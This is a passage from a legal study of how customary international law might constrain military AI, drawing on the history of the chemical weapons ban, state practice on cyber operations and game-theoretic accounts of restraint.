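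The Court's answer would depend heavily on how the Assembly worded its request. If the Assembly asked whether autonomous weapons are lawful "in any circumstance", the judges could point to the missile-defence gun and find no general ban. A more useful question would be what distinction and precautions require of a commander who activates a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike. The Court could then say whether the duty of human judgement follows from existing law, which is the main dispute over the second candidate rule. It could also say whether the duty to review new weapons binds states outside Additional Protocol I. In 1996 it held that the protocol's rules bind every state if they merely expressed existing custom when adopted, but it did not decide whether the article on weapons reviews was one of them.

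The written statements could be as valuable as the opinion. In 1996 the nuclear powers were led by the proceedings to say on the record that humanitarian law governs their nuclear weapons, and the judges quoted them. A case on military AI would give governments that have said little about the subject a reason to set out their legal position, though some might use the proceedings to deny that any duty of human control exists.

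A request for an advisory opinion could also backfire. Judging by the 1996 opinion, the judges would readily affirm that IHL applies to military AI, but they might well find no customary ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments opposed to a ban could cite that finding for decades, even though it would describe the law only as it stood on the day of the opinion.

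## Chemical weapons: a customary ban that grew from treaties

Customary law now forbids every state to use chemical weapons, both in wars between countries and in civil wars. No other weapons ban has spread so widely, which makes it the obvious precedent for a customary limit on military AI. But states wrote this ban into treaties first, and over most of the twentieth century custom extended it to governments and conflicts that the treaties did not cover.

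### The first ban fails

The parties to the Hague Declaration of 1899 agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars among the parties, and it lapsed once a non-party joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. The Hague rules on land warfare, adopted at the same conference, repeated a much older ban on poison.

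On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile and that France had used gas first. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September. By 1918 all the main armies on the western front were firing gas shells, and by common estimates gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war.

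Governments mostly defended their use of gas in the war by pleading retaliation or reading the declaration narrowly, and hardly any claimed a general right to use it. Their conduct alone would have ended the rule, but the International Court of Justice later treated excuses of this kind as support for a rule in its Nicaragua judgment. In 1915, though, the excuses depended on a treaty, since governments argued about the word "projectile" only because the declaration contained it.

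### A promise not to use gas first

Public opinion condemned gas as soon as the First World War was over, according to the ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments banned the use of poisonous gases and bacteria in war, but not the making or storing of gas. They wanted the ban to be "universally accepted as a part of International Law". Many of them, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, attached reservations under which the Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards an enemy that used gas first. For these states, the Protocol amounted to a mutual promise not to use gas first.

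Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in December 1935. Italy claimed the attacks were reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, and lifted them in 1936, after Italy won.

Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and it used gas in China from 1937. When China complained, the League's Council recalled in May 1938 that international law condemned toxic gas as a method of war, but Japan went on using it. The Council's statement was an early sign of a rule wider than the treaty, because the treaty did not bind Japan.

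In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another in battle. (Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.) Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, so by the *Lotus* reasoning it proves little about law. A statement by President Roosevelt in June 1943 is better evidence. He said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and promised that the United States would use it only if an enemy did so first. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, so he could not have been merely describing its treaty duties. But "general opinion" is not quite the same as law, and a promise not to use gas first also suited a policy of deterrence.

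### The vote of 1969

By 1969 American forces had used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam for several years. Sweden and a group of non-aligned states proposed a General Assembly resolution to cover both. In Resolution 2603 A, the Assembly declared that the generally recognised rules of international law, as embodied in the Geneva Protocol, forbade the use in international armed conflicts of any chemical agent chosen for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants.

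The resolution passed on 16 December 1969 by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) shows Australia, Portugal and the United States voting against, and Britain, France, Canada and Japan among those abstaining. About a third of the states taking part withheld their support. Under the test the International Court of Justice applied to the nuclear resolutions in 1996, that many negative votes and abstentions would prevent the resolution from proving a customary rule as broad as its text.

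On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 2603 B, which called for strict observance of the Protocol's principles, by 120 votes to none with one abstention, according to a United Nations table of the session's resolutions. The difference between the two votes suggests that most of the opposition to 2603 A concerned its breadth, especially its coverage of tear gas and herbicides. President Nixon had renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons three weeks earlier.

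Iraq, Syria, Sudan and the Soviet Union all voted for the broad version. Iraq and Syria later used poison gas, and Sudan and Russia now face accusations of using banned chemicals. A government can easily vote for a rule at the UN without following it, which is one reason the Court also looks for practice.

### What states said about Iraq

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian forces from 1983, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as responsible until 1986. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used gas but said Iran had done so first. Iraq had also used chemical weapons against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands of people in the town of Halabja in March 1988.

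The Protocol bans gas "in war", which many lawyers took to mean war between states. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered this gap in 1995, in an appeal by Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. He argued that the tribunal could not try him for violations of the laws of war committed in an internal conflict. No one had accused him of using gas, but the judges used chemical weapons to illustrate how rules for wars between states had spread to civil wars.

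Their evidence was mostly diplomatic. In September 1988 the twelve members of the European Community condemned the reported attacks on the Kurds and called for respect for humanitarian law. Britain called the attack on Halabja a grave violation of the Protocol and of humanitarian law. The West German parliament rejected the argument that a government may use poison gas on its own territory because the Protocol does not expressly forbid it. The US State Department acknowledged the doubt about the words "in war", but said that using chemical weapons against civilians would break the customary law governing internal conflicts.

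Iraq denied the attacks. Turkey, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other governments in the region also disputed the American account, but they argued about the facts, not about whether such attacks would be legal. The judges concluded that a "general consensus" had emerged that the ban also applied in civil wars.

Critics reasonably find this record thin. Since Britain and West Germany belonged to the Twelve, the tribunal quoted condemnations from only thirteen governments, twelve of them European. Several relied on the Protocol, whose scope was itself in doubt. The American text was guidance for answering the press, and it left open whether gas could be used against rebel fighters. Iranian troops had entered Halabja shortly before the attack, so Britain may have had the war between Iraq and Iran in mind. The tribunal also reasoned that a weapon too inhumane for war between states must be too inhumane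 for civil war. This is a persuasive moral argument, but it isn't evidence of what states do or accept as law.

The most valuable evidence came from Iraq itself. In September 1988 it reaffirmed its commitment to the Protocol, and on 3 October its foreign minister confirmed to US Secretary of State George Shultz that this ruled out using chemical weapons inside Iraq as well as against foreign enemies. Iraq could have argued that the Protocol did not cover its treatment of its own population, but it gave up that argument when it had the strongest interest in using it. That makes its position stronger evidence than another condemnation from a distant government.

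### The 1993 Convention and the duties of outsiders

States filled most of the remaining gaps with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its parties promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which rules out using them in retaliation or in civil wars. They must also destroy their stocks, admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and accept the articles without reservations. The OPCW has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it.

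In 2005 the ICRC published a large study of customary humanitarian law. Its Rule 74 states that custom prohibits the use of chemical weapons in both international and internal conflicts, so the ban binds armed groups and states that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some governments and scholars have criticised how the study weighed evidence, but Rule 74 is one of its better-supported findings, because governments accused of using gas almost never claim a right to do so.

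Syria had joined the 1925 Protocol, but until 2013 it was one of the few states outside the Convention, so its conduct could help to confirm the customary rule. On 21 August that year, before it joined, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The British government, in its published legal position, described the attack as a breach of the customary ban. The Security Council condemned it in Resolution 2118 as a violation of international law, but did not name the source of the rule. President Obama was less careful about the distinction between custom and treaty, saying that governments representing 98 percent of the world's population had approved a treaty against these weapons.

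These statements are good evidence that states consider the ban binding on everyone, but Obama's remark also shows how much they rely on the treaty when they say so. Syria's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. It joined the Convention that September under American threat of attack and Russian pressure, so its accession is weak evidence of whether it already felt a legal duty.

### Tear gas and herbicides

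States never developed a settled custom on whether the 1925 Protocol covered tear gas. Britain said in 1930 that it did, and France agreed, but the United States objected. In February 1970, while its troops were using a tear gas called CS in Northern Ireland, Britain announced that the Protocol did not cover CS.

The United States narrowed its practice without conceding the legal point. In a 1975 executive order, President Ford gave up the first use of tear gas in war except to save lives in defensive situations, such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners. He also gave up the first use of herbicides in war except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. The order describes both decisions as "national policy", so the restraint cannot be treated as acceptance of a customary duty.

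In Article I(5) of the 1993 Convention, the parties undertake not to use riot-control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", a ban that custom had not established. They may still use these agents for policing, and they left "method of warfare" undefined, so the United States could join and keep its 1975 exceptions. The Convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble. Rule 75 of the ICRC's study treats the ban on tear gas in warfare as customary. Rule 76 prohibits particular uses of herbicides, such as attacks on vegetation that is not a military target and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians.

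Governments now apply the tear-gas rule beyond the Convention's members. Oman joined a group of 23 countries in condemning the use of riot-control agents in Israeli military operations against civilians, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025). Israel has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so Article I(5) does not bind it. But the group appealed to international law and the Convention together, so its statement only modestly supports a separate customary rule.

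The second candidate rule, human judgement and control, could easily stall in the same way. Nearly every government can agree that people should control the use of force, just as nearly every government condemned mustard gas. But a major power could still describe its own controls as national policy rather than a legal obligation, as President Ford did.

### Use and denial up to 2026

Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the Convention, even after inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* mentions the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma, both of which the United States responded to with airstrikes.

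Investigators are still working through the cases. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that they had found reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Syria's new government, which replaced Assad's in December 2024, is helping to find the remaining chemical weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

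In Ukraine, the dispute is mainly about tear gas. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of* (Dunya News, 2026). In one case from September 2024, OPCW-approved laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from a trench where Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade. Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers into the open and then shoot them. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy claimed that Ukraine's report on the 2024 attack relied on a fabricated social media post, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian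 troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and later imposed sanctions. It published no evidence, and Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on Washington to release it. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reports that former OPCW officials have since found evidence of possible use. Sudan denied the charge and complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. In July 2026 Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

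None of these governments has argued in its defense that the law allows chemical weapons. Their denials support the ban under the Nicaragua reasoning, and Sudan's complaint about procedure even appeals to the treaty's own procedures. But all three belong to the Convention, so their answers are better evidence about the treaty than about custom. Repeated use that goes unpunished could still weaken the rule.

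Enforcement is also weaker than the rule. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and its staff cannot open an investigation in Sudan on their own initiative. In November 2026 it was short of a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

### If there had been no treaties

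Without the treaties, opponents of gas could have invoked the old ban on poison and the general rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering. Those rules did not stop any of the main armies after 1915, and they do not obviously forbid firing mustard gas at soldiers in a desert without civilians. Their only other evidence would have been restraint in the Second World War, which fear explains, and a General Assembly vote in which a third of the participants withheld support. Gas would probably have had the same status as nuclear weapons in 1996, widely condemned but with no specific customary ban.

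The treaties gave governments an agreed wording to cite against Italy, Iraq and Syria, and citing it repeatedly did much to turn the ban into custom. The 1919 peace treaty with Germany referred to the use of poisonous gas as already prohibited, which could suggest that the treaties only recorded an existing belief. But many governments attached reservations to the 1925 Protocol because they wanted to remain free to use gas against any enemy outside it, so it is hard to believe they thought a universal ban existed. Treaties weren't sufficient on their own, as the failure of the 1899 declaration shows.

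Of the five candidate rules, only two have much treaty text behind them. The application of existing IHL rests on the general conventions. The duty to review new weapons rests on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which could come to bind states outside the protocol, as the gas ban did for states outside its treaties. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks most like the gas ban because it would outlaw one kind of use, but states have no agreed wording to invoke when someone breaks it. They also have no agreed wording for a rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons. Public promises by the nuclear powers could do for that rule what Roosevelt's promise did for the gas ban, though his promise also left the law uncertain.

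Gas was easier to ban for other reasons too. It leaves recognisable injuries, and often residues that a laboratory can identify years later. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one with a pilot, and the attacker holds the records that would show the difference. Poison also carried a stigma centuries before Ypres, which the injured veterans of 1918 strengthened, while military AI has no comparable history.

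Armies also lost relatively little by giving up gas. It drifts with the wind, masks protect against it, and it can contaminate ground that the attacker wants to cross. The United States held out longest over tear gas and herbicides, the chemicals it found most useful. Armies expect far more from AI, including faster targeting and fewer of their own soldiers at risk, so they are likely to resist a broad ban more strongly.

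The chemical ban does offer one solution that would suit AI. Because chemicals such as chlorine have common industrial uses, the Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by the purpose for which someone uses or keeps a substance. The OPCW's director-general applied this principle in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin first found in frogs. OPCW records show that the director-general considered any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity to be a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. States could likewise forbid the use of autonomous systems against people without banning software that also has civilian uses.

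## Cyber operations: what silence and cautious statements prove

In a cyber operation, a state uses code to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems in another country. Governments accused of this usually deny the facts, as they do when accused of using poison gas. Accusers can point to an agreed rule against poison gas, but in cyber cases they often name no rule at all. States have agreed since 2013 that international law applies to cyber operations, but they have no treaty on military ones and little settled custom on what the law forbids. (The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, deals with crime.) The first candidate rule, that existing IHL applies to military AI, could settle just as little about what is forbidden.

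### Agreement that the law applies

The General Assembly has had computer security on its agenda since the late 1990s, and for years it left the details to small groups of government experts, separate from the Geneva group on autonomous weapons. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that in 2013 the experts recognised for the first time that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology.

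The next group, in 2015, separated law from policy. It listed legal principles such as sovereign equality and non-intervention, and noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction "where applicable", without naming humanitarian law. As policy, it adopted eleven norms of responsible behaviour, which it labelled voluntary and non-binding. Under these norms, states should not, for example, deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents.

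A further group of experts failed to reach consensus in 2017, partly over how the law applies. Its successor mentioned IHL in 2021, but said only that it applies in armed conflict and that states needed to study how and when it does. That year, a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed that international law applies. Its report was less detailed than the experts' but had the backing of the whole membership.

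A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher counted 44 states speaking on international law in its first session and 73 in its last. Yet the main addition to the legal section of the final report, in July 2025, was a list of training efforts. States again affirmed that international law applies, but they recorded only "diverse views" on sovereignty, state responsibility, IHL and due diligence (the duty to act against harmful operations launched from one's own territory).

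Governments explained their positions in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). Russia called the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law unacceptable and asked for a new convention. Cuba objected that applying international humanitarian law would tacitly accept the possibility of armed conflict in cyberspace. El Salvador regretted the removal of a sentence saying that a cyber operation could count as a use of force if its scale and effects matched those of traditional means. Australia regretted that the paragraph recording the "diverse views" did not mention human rights law.

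The report also created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which works by consensus and had to hold its organisational session by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, proposed that the forum begin with sovereignty, state responsibility, the use of force, IHL and human rights. These topics make up most of the subject, so much remains open thirteen years after governments agreed that the law applies.

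A deletion from a consensus text is poor evidence against a rule, since a few objectors can force it. Governments' statements on the record are better evidence. Russia's statement counts against the view that existing law already covers the field. Egypt wanted more discussion of existing law but insisted that this did not rule out a new treaty. Its position is compatible with a customary rule, for the reason Judge Shahabuddeen gave in the nuclear case.

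### The Tallinn Manuals

A NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, tried to fill the gap by inviting international lawyers to write down how existing law governs cyber operations. The American law professor Michael Schmitt edited the resulting manual on cyber warfare, published in 2013, and a second edition in 2017 that also covers peacetime. Each short rule comes with a commentary that explains it and records where the experts disagreed.

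Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. The experts agreed on a similar test for when a state may defend itself, but they disagreed about how it applied to Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Because the test did not settle even this well-studied case, it will leave many others in dispute.

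The experts took part in a personal capacity, and only states can create custom. The International Law Commission accepts scholarly writing as an aid to identifying rules, but it cannot replace the practice behind them. Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* begins with a remark that the goal of the restatement was to say what the law was in June 2012. If governments later act differently, the restatement may be out of date, or it may have described a rule that never existed.

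The manuals can still influence custom if a government adopts one of their rules as its own view of the law. The Dutch government did this in 2019 when it broadly endorsed the manual's approach to sovereignty. The sentence that El Salvador wanted to keep in the UN report closely follows Rule 69. If the agreed text had included that sentence, the experts' test would have had the support of every UN member. Gronke and Steinbrecher list Russia and Israel among the states that resisted language on when an operation amounts to force.

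### Eleven incidents

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (American Journal of International Law, 2018), the Israeli lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany tested whether states were using the manuals. They compared the first manual's rules with what the victims and the accused did and said in eleven cyber operations from the years after it came out. The cases included attacks on American banks, the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, the theft of Democratic Party emails before the 2016 election, and the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017.

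Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manuals' rules, and that governments differed in how much legal certainty they wanted. Victim states often said nothing about international law or referred to it vaguely. The United States used the language of criminal law when it charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and its attorney general promised to let nobody "sabotage American financial institutions". President Obama called the Sony hack an act of "cybervandalism". He justified sanctions on Russia over the election by citing "established international norms of behavior", which may or may not refer to law. The accused governments denied involvement.

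Denials strengthened the ban on chemical weapons only because the accusers had invoked a rule. If the victim of a cyber operation complains only of vandalism and the suspect replies "it wasn't us", neither has taken a position on the law.

Victims may avoid legal language because they run similar operations themselves, fear exposing the sources that identified the attacker, or don't want to raise expectations of retaliation. None of these reasons amounts to a belief that the attack was lawful. The eleven cases therefore establish neither a prohibition nor a permission.

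The study is also eight years old and covers only operations that became public. Some governments have since spoken more plainly. In October 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber attacks in "flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which rule Russia had broken. Efrony and Shany thought a need for coordinated responses might push states towards the manuals' rules, and the many national positions published since partly support that view.

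### Is sovereignty a rule or only a principle?

All governments accept that sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, matters online, but they disagree over whether violating it is enough to make a cyber operation illegal. Suppose a foreign agency disables a ministry's servers for a day, without using anything like armed force or trying to make the government change its policy. If sovereignty is a rule, the operation may be illegal, and the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender stop. If it is only a principle behind other rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention, the victim probably has no legal complaint.

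Britain took the second view in May 2018, when its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current law contained no separate rule of this kind for cyber activity. Three months earlier, a British minister had blamed Russia for NotPetya and said that the attack showed "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". The two statements are consistent if sovereignty is a principle that a state can disregard without committing a separate legal wrong. The word "sovereignty" in a press release is therefore weak evidence that a government believes such a rule exists.

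France and the Netherlands published the opposite view in 2019, and others followed. These states still disagree about how much harm a breach requires, including whether an intrusion that damages nothing counts as one.

| Position | Is sovereignty a rule that an operation can breach? | Would secretly entering a ministry's server, without damage, breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 and 2021 | No | Not on that ground |
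| Netherlands, 2019 | Yes | Unclear, since the exact limits are still forming |
| France, 2019 | Yes | Possibly, since unauthorised entry may be enough |
| Germany, 2021 | Yes | Probably not, if the effects are negligible |
| African Union, 2024 | Yes | Yes, with no minimum level of harm |

Those who see sovereignty as a binding rule can cite the International Court of Justice. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters without permission, although the sweep did not threaten Albania's political independence. In 1986 it also treated American flights over Nicaragua as a breach of sovereignty. If a ship or an aircraft can breach the rule without using force, it is not obvious why a cyber operation could not.

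Opponents reply that governments constantly enter one another's networks and few victims call it illegal. In March 2020 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that because many states had stayed publicly silent about known intrusions, one could not conclude that custom forbids all of them. In 1999, however, his department's lawyers thought that an unauthorised intrusion might well come to count as a violation of the victim's sovereignty. At the 2026 plenary Israel said, according to the United Nations transcript, that practice from the physical world doesn't automatically apply to data, which can cross several jurisdictions at once.

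Even states that value sovereignty highly can weaken the case for a sovereignty rule. In December 2024, Belarus suggested that governments list the norms not yet in effect, and gave national sovereignty and non-interference as examples of possible new norms, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024). Read literally, the suggestion concedes that the rule does not exist yet, though Belarus also accepted that the principles of the Charter can, in principle, apply.

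Those who say a rule exists have the better argument. The older cases protected territory against intrusion by any means, and Britain is nearly alone in publicly denying the rule altogether. But little of the rule's content is settled. A lawyer advising a cyber command could say that a large enough disruption would be illegal, but not how large it would have to be.

### More than a hundred published positions

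The number of official positions has grown quickly. The African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members in January 2024, and the European Union issued a declaration for its 27 members later that year. At the 2026 plenary, the EU said that over 100 states had individual or collective positions. The two regional texts account for up to 82 of these states, so at least about 19 others must have issued their own positions. Italy was updating its 2021 position, and Estonia was reviewing its own for the third time.

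Public statements of this kind are among the clearest evidence of *opinio juris*, and a similar collection on autonomous weapons would be useful. But the number of states these statements cover overstates how many governments have worked out a view. South Africa is covered by the African position, yet it said in 2026 that its national position was still developing. States also agree less on the details. New Zealand observed that they agree on the ban on coercive cyber intervention but not on when an operation becomes coercive.

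The positions also do not supply practice that would settle those thresholds. Estonia proposed that governments exchange experience of how they assess the legality of planned operations and respond to unlawful ones. That would be more useful than another general statement, but few armed forces are likely to volunteer such information. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the criteria his country used to assess events in cyberspace were classified.

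### When silence counts

Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 10(3), states' failure to react to a practice over time may serve as evidence that they accept it as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction. A state was in a position to react only if it knew of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. Circumstances normally call for a reaction only when the practice affects the state's interests or rights.

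A secret operation meets these conditions poorly. Until researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010, Iran had no public explanation for its failing centrifuges, so its silence about the code proved nothing. Iran then accused its enemies. Press reports attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government officially acknowledged it or defended it as lawful. Other states therefore had no legal claim to accept or reject. Brazil's failure to protest, for example, is almost no evidence of what it thought the law was.

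Problems with attribution also make silence hard to interpret. A victim may know that someone attacked its systems but not who did, or may know from intelligence that it cannot reveal. Malawi said at the 2026 plenary that technical analysis can identify the source of an operation, but that attributing it to a state is a legal judgement that requires credible evidence. A government without that evidence has good reason to stay quiet.

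Small states may lack the staff to react even when everything is public. Kiribati told the same meeting that its delegation had three people, and that the official who would draft its position on international law also had to do everything else. The Pacific Islands Forum asked for legal training before any talks on new obligations. If a court read these states' silence as consent, it would be treating a shortage of lawyers as evidence of a legal view.

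Silence is stronger evidence of acceptance when it follows a public claim. When Wright announced that sovereignty was not a separate rule, other governments knew who was speaking and what he meant, and France and the Netherlands responded within about a year. Governments that had capable legal departments but did not respond took a greater risk that their silence would be read as acceptance.

Ney used silence more narrowly, to argue that nobody had shown a general prohibition on intrusions. He was largely right about that, and his argument did not require proof that states had accepted intrusions. Secrecy deprives both sides of evidence, but it hurts those who assert a ban more because they have to prove it.

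### Do "voluntary" norms stay voluntary?

On one view, states kept the eleven norms from becoming law by calling them voluntary. Britain applied this reasoning in 2021 to the norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. It argued that because states had described this norm as non-binding, practice had not yet established a due-diligence rule specific to cyberspace. The argument is sound within limits, since a state that follows a norm it considers optional is not showing a sense of legal duty.

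But the label describes what governments meant when they adopted the text, and they can change their minds. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding in 1948, and many lawyers now regard parts of it as custom. The label also cannot cancel older law. *Corfu Channel* recognised a duty not to knowingly allow one's territory to be used against the rights of other states, and if that duty covers computers, it binds states regardless of the 2015 norm. South Africa mixed the language of voluntary norms and legal duties at the 2026 plenary, saying that states "should" not allow such use and then that a state notified of harmful activity "must" take reasonable steps.

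Repetition alone will not turn the norms into law. According to Digital Watch, the United States stressed in December 2024 that all states had repeatedly endorsed them by consensus. But governments have also kept calling them voluntary. The United Nations compendium shows that in July 2025 eleven states, including Russia, China and Iran, again described the existing norms as "voluntary, non-binding" and asked for binding rules as well. That label would begin to lose its force if victims accused attackers of breaking the law by doing what a norm discourages, and if the accused responded with legal arguments, but neither has become common so far.

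### When the software is inside a weapon

Some of these obstacles are smaller for autonomous weapons. A missile leaves wreckage, and its victim can often tell who fired it. Israel's argument about data is also harder to make when the software steers an explosive towards a person or a building, because the rules on distinction and precautions have long applied to such attacks. The CCW's parties accepted in 2019 that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, so the first candidate rule is better supported than its cyber equivalent.

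Attribution is a problem here too, though the unknown is more often whether a person or a program chose the target than which state attacked. Other governments cannot object to autonomous targeting that they do not know about, and armies have reasons to hide it. Other governments' silence after a strike would therefore be little evidence of their views on the second candidate rule, human judgement and control, or the third, a ban on targeting people. Secrecy also limits the evidence for the fourth, on weapons reviews, because if an army keeps its reviews secret, outsiders can't tell whether it conducts them or regards them as a legal duty. Secrecy matters less for a rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons, since the evidence for it would come mostly from public statements.

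By contrast, if a government publishes a legal position that allows machines to select human targets without supervision, states that consider this illegal have a clear occasion to object. Their silence could later count against them.

The sovereignty dispute is the closest example of what could go wrong with a rule on human judgement and control. Governments could all endorse human control and still disagree, as the ICRC and Jensen do, over whether failing to exercise it is unlawful in itself. A military power could argue, as Britain did about sovereignty, that human control is only a principle, which underlies the rules on attacks but cannot be breached separately. Supporters of the rule would need governments to say expressly that using a weapon without adequate human control is unlawful even if it happens to strike a legitimate target.

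## Restraint without a treaty: what theory and other cases show

A court can recognise a customary rule once states follow it as law, but the legal test does not explain why they would start. Restraint is especially hard to explain for military AI, because an army that ignores a limit may gain an advantage and, as with cyber operations, may never be accused. Some scholars try to explain restraint through states' interests, while others study how officials come to regard some conduct as normal and other conduct as unthinkable.

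### Four explanations from self-interest

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999) that four patterns explain what lawyers call custom. The simplest is coincidence of interest, in which each state does what suits it whatever the others do. An army will keep an officer in charge of its drones, even without a rule, if it fears they will hit its own troops. In coercion, a strong state makes a weaker one comply, for instance by refusing to sell it missiles. In coordination, states gain from doing the same thing and have no reason to stop, as when two navies agree on lights to mark uncrewed ships.

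Cooperation is harder because each state would gain by breaking the rule while the other keeps it, though both lose if both break it. Each holds back only because it expects the other to respond to a breach.

Goldsmith and Posner studied neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction. They concluded that most supposed rules in these fields reflected interests that happened to coincide, and that coercion or cooperation between pairs of states explained the rest. They doubted that cooperation would work among many states.

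Their account fits some of the candidate rules well. Every nuclear power has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, above all the fear of losing control of its arsenal. Most armies also want to test a weapon before they depend on it, whether or not the law requires a review. Rules like these would be stable, but the conduct behind them would be weak evidence of *opinio juris*, because states would probably behave the same way without the law.

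Norman and Trachtman (2005), in *The Customary International Law Game*, replied that the contrast between law and self-interest is false. A rule can change what is in a state's interest because other states may punish a breach, so finding a selfish motive for some conduct doesn't prove that the law had no effect. They also read *opinio juris* as an intention to propose or accept a rule. This removes the old puzzle of how the first state to comply could already be obeying the custom it is helping to create. They accept, however, that pure coincidence of interest or pure coercion creates no custom.

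The reply succeeds as theory. It shows that custom can affect behaviour, but Norman and Trachtman offer no data on how often it does.

### A worked example: keeping a human check

In a hypothetical rivalry, states A and B have weapons that would fire faster if no officer had to confirm each target. Every year, each state decides whether to keep this check. The numbers below are illustrative and follow the payoffs in Norman and Trachtman's standard example. Higher numbers mean greater security for a state over the year, taking into account the risk of accidental war.

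| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops the check | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If the two states choose only once, both drop the check. By dropping its own, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its check, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so each ends up with 2, although both could have had 3 by keeping the check.

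Repetition changes the result. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to next year's security compared with this year's, so that *d* = 0.8 means next year counts for 80 percent as much. This weight also reflects the chance that the rivalry will continue. Assume each state keeps its check until it catches the other without one, and then drops its own for good.

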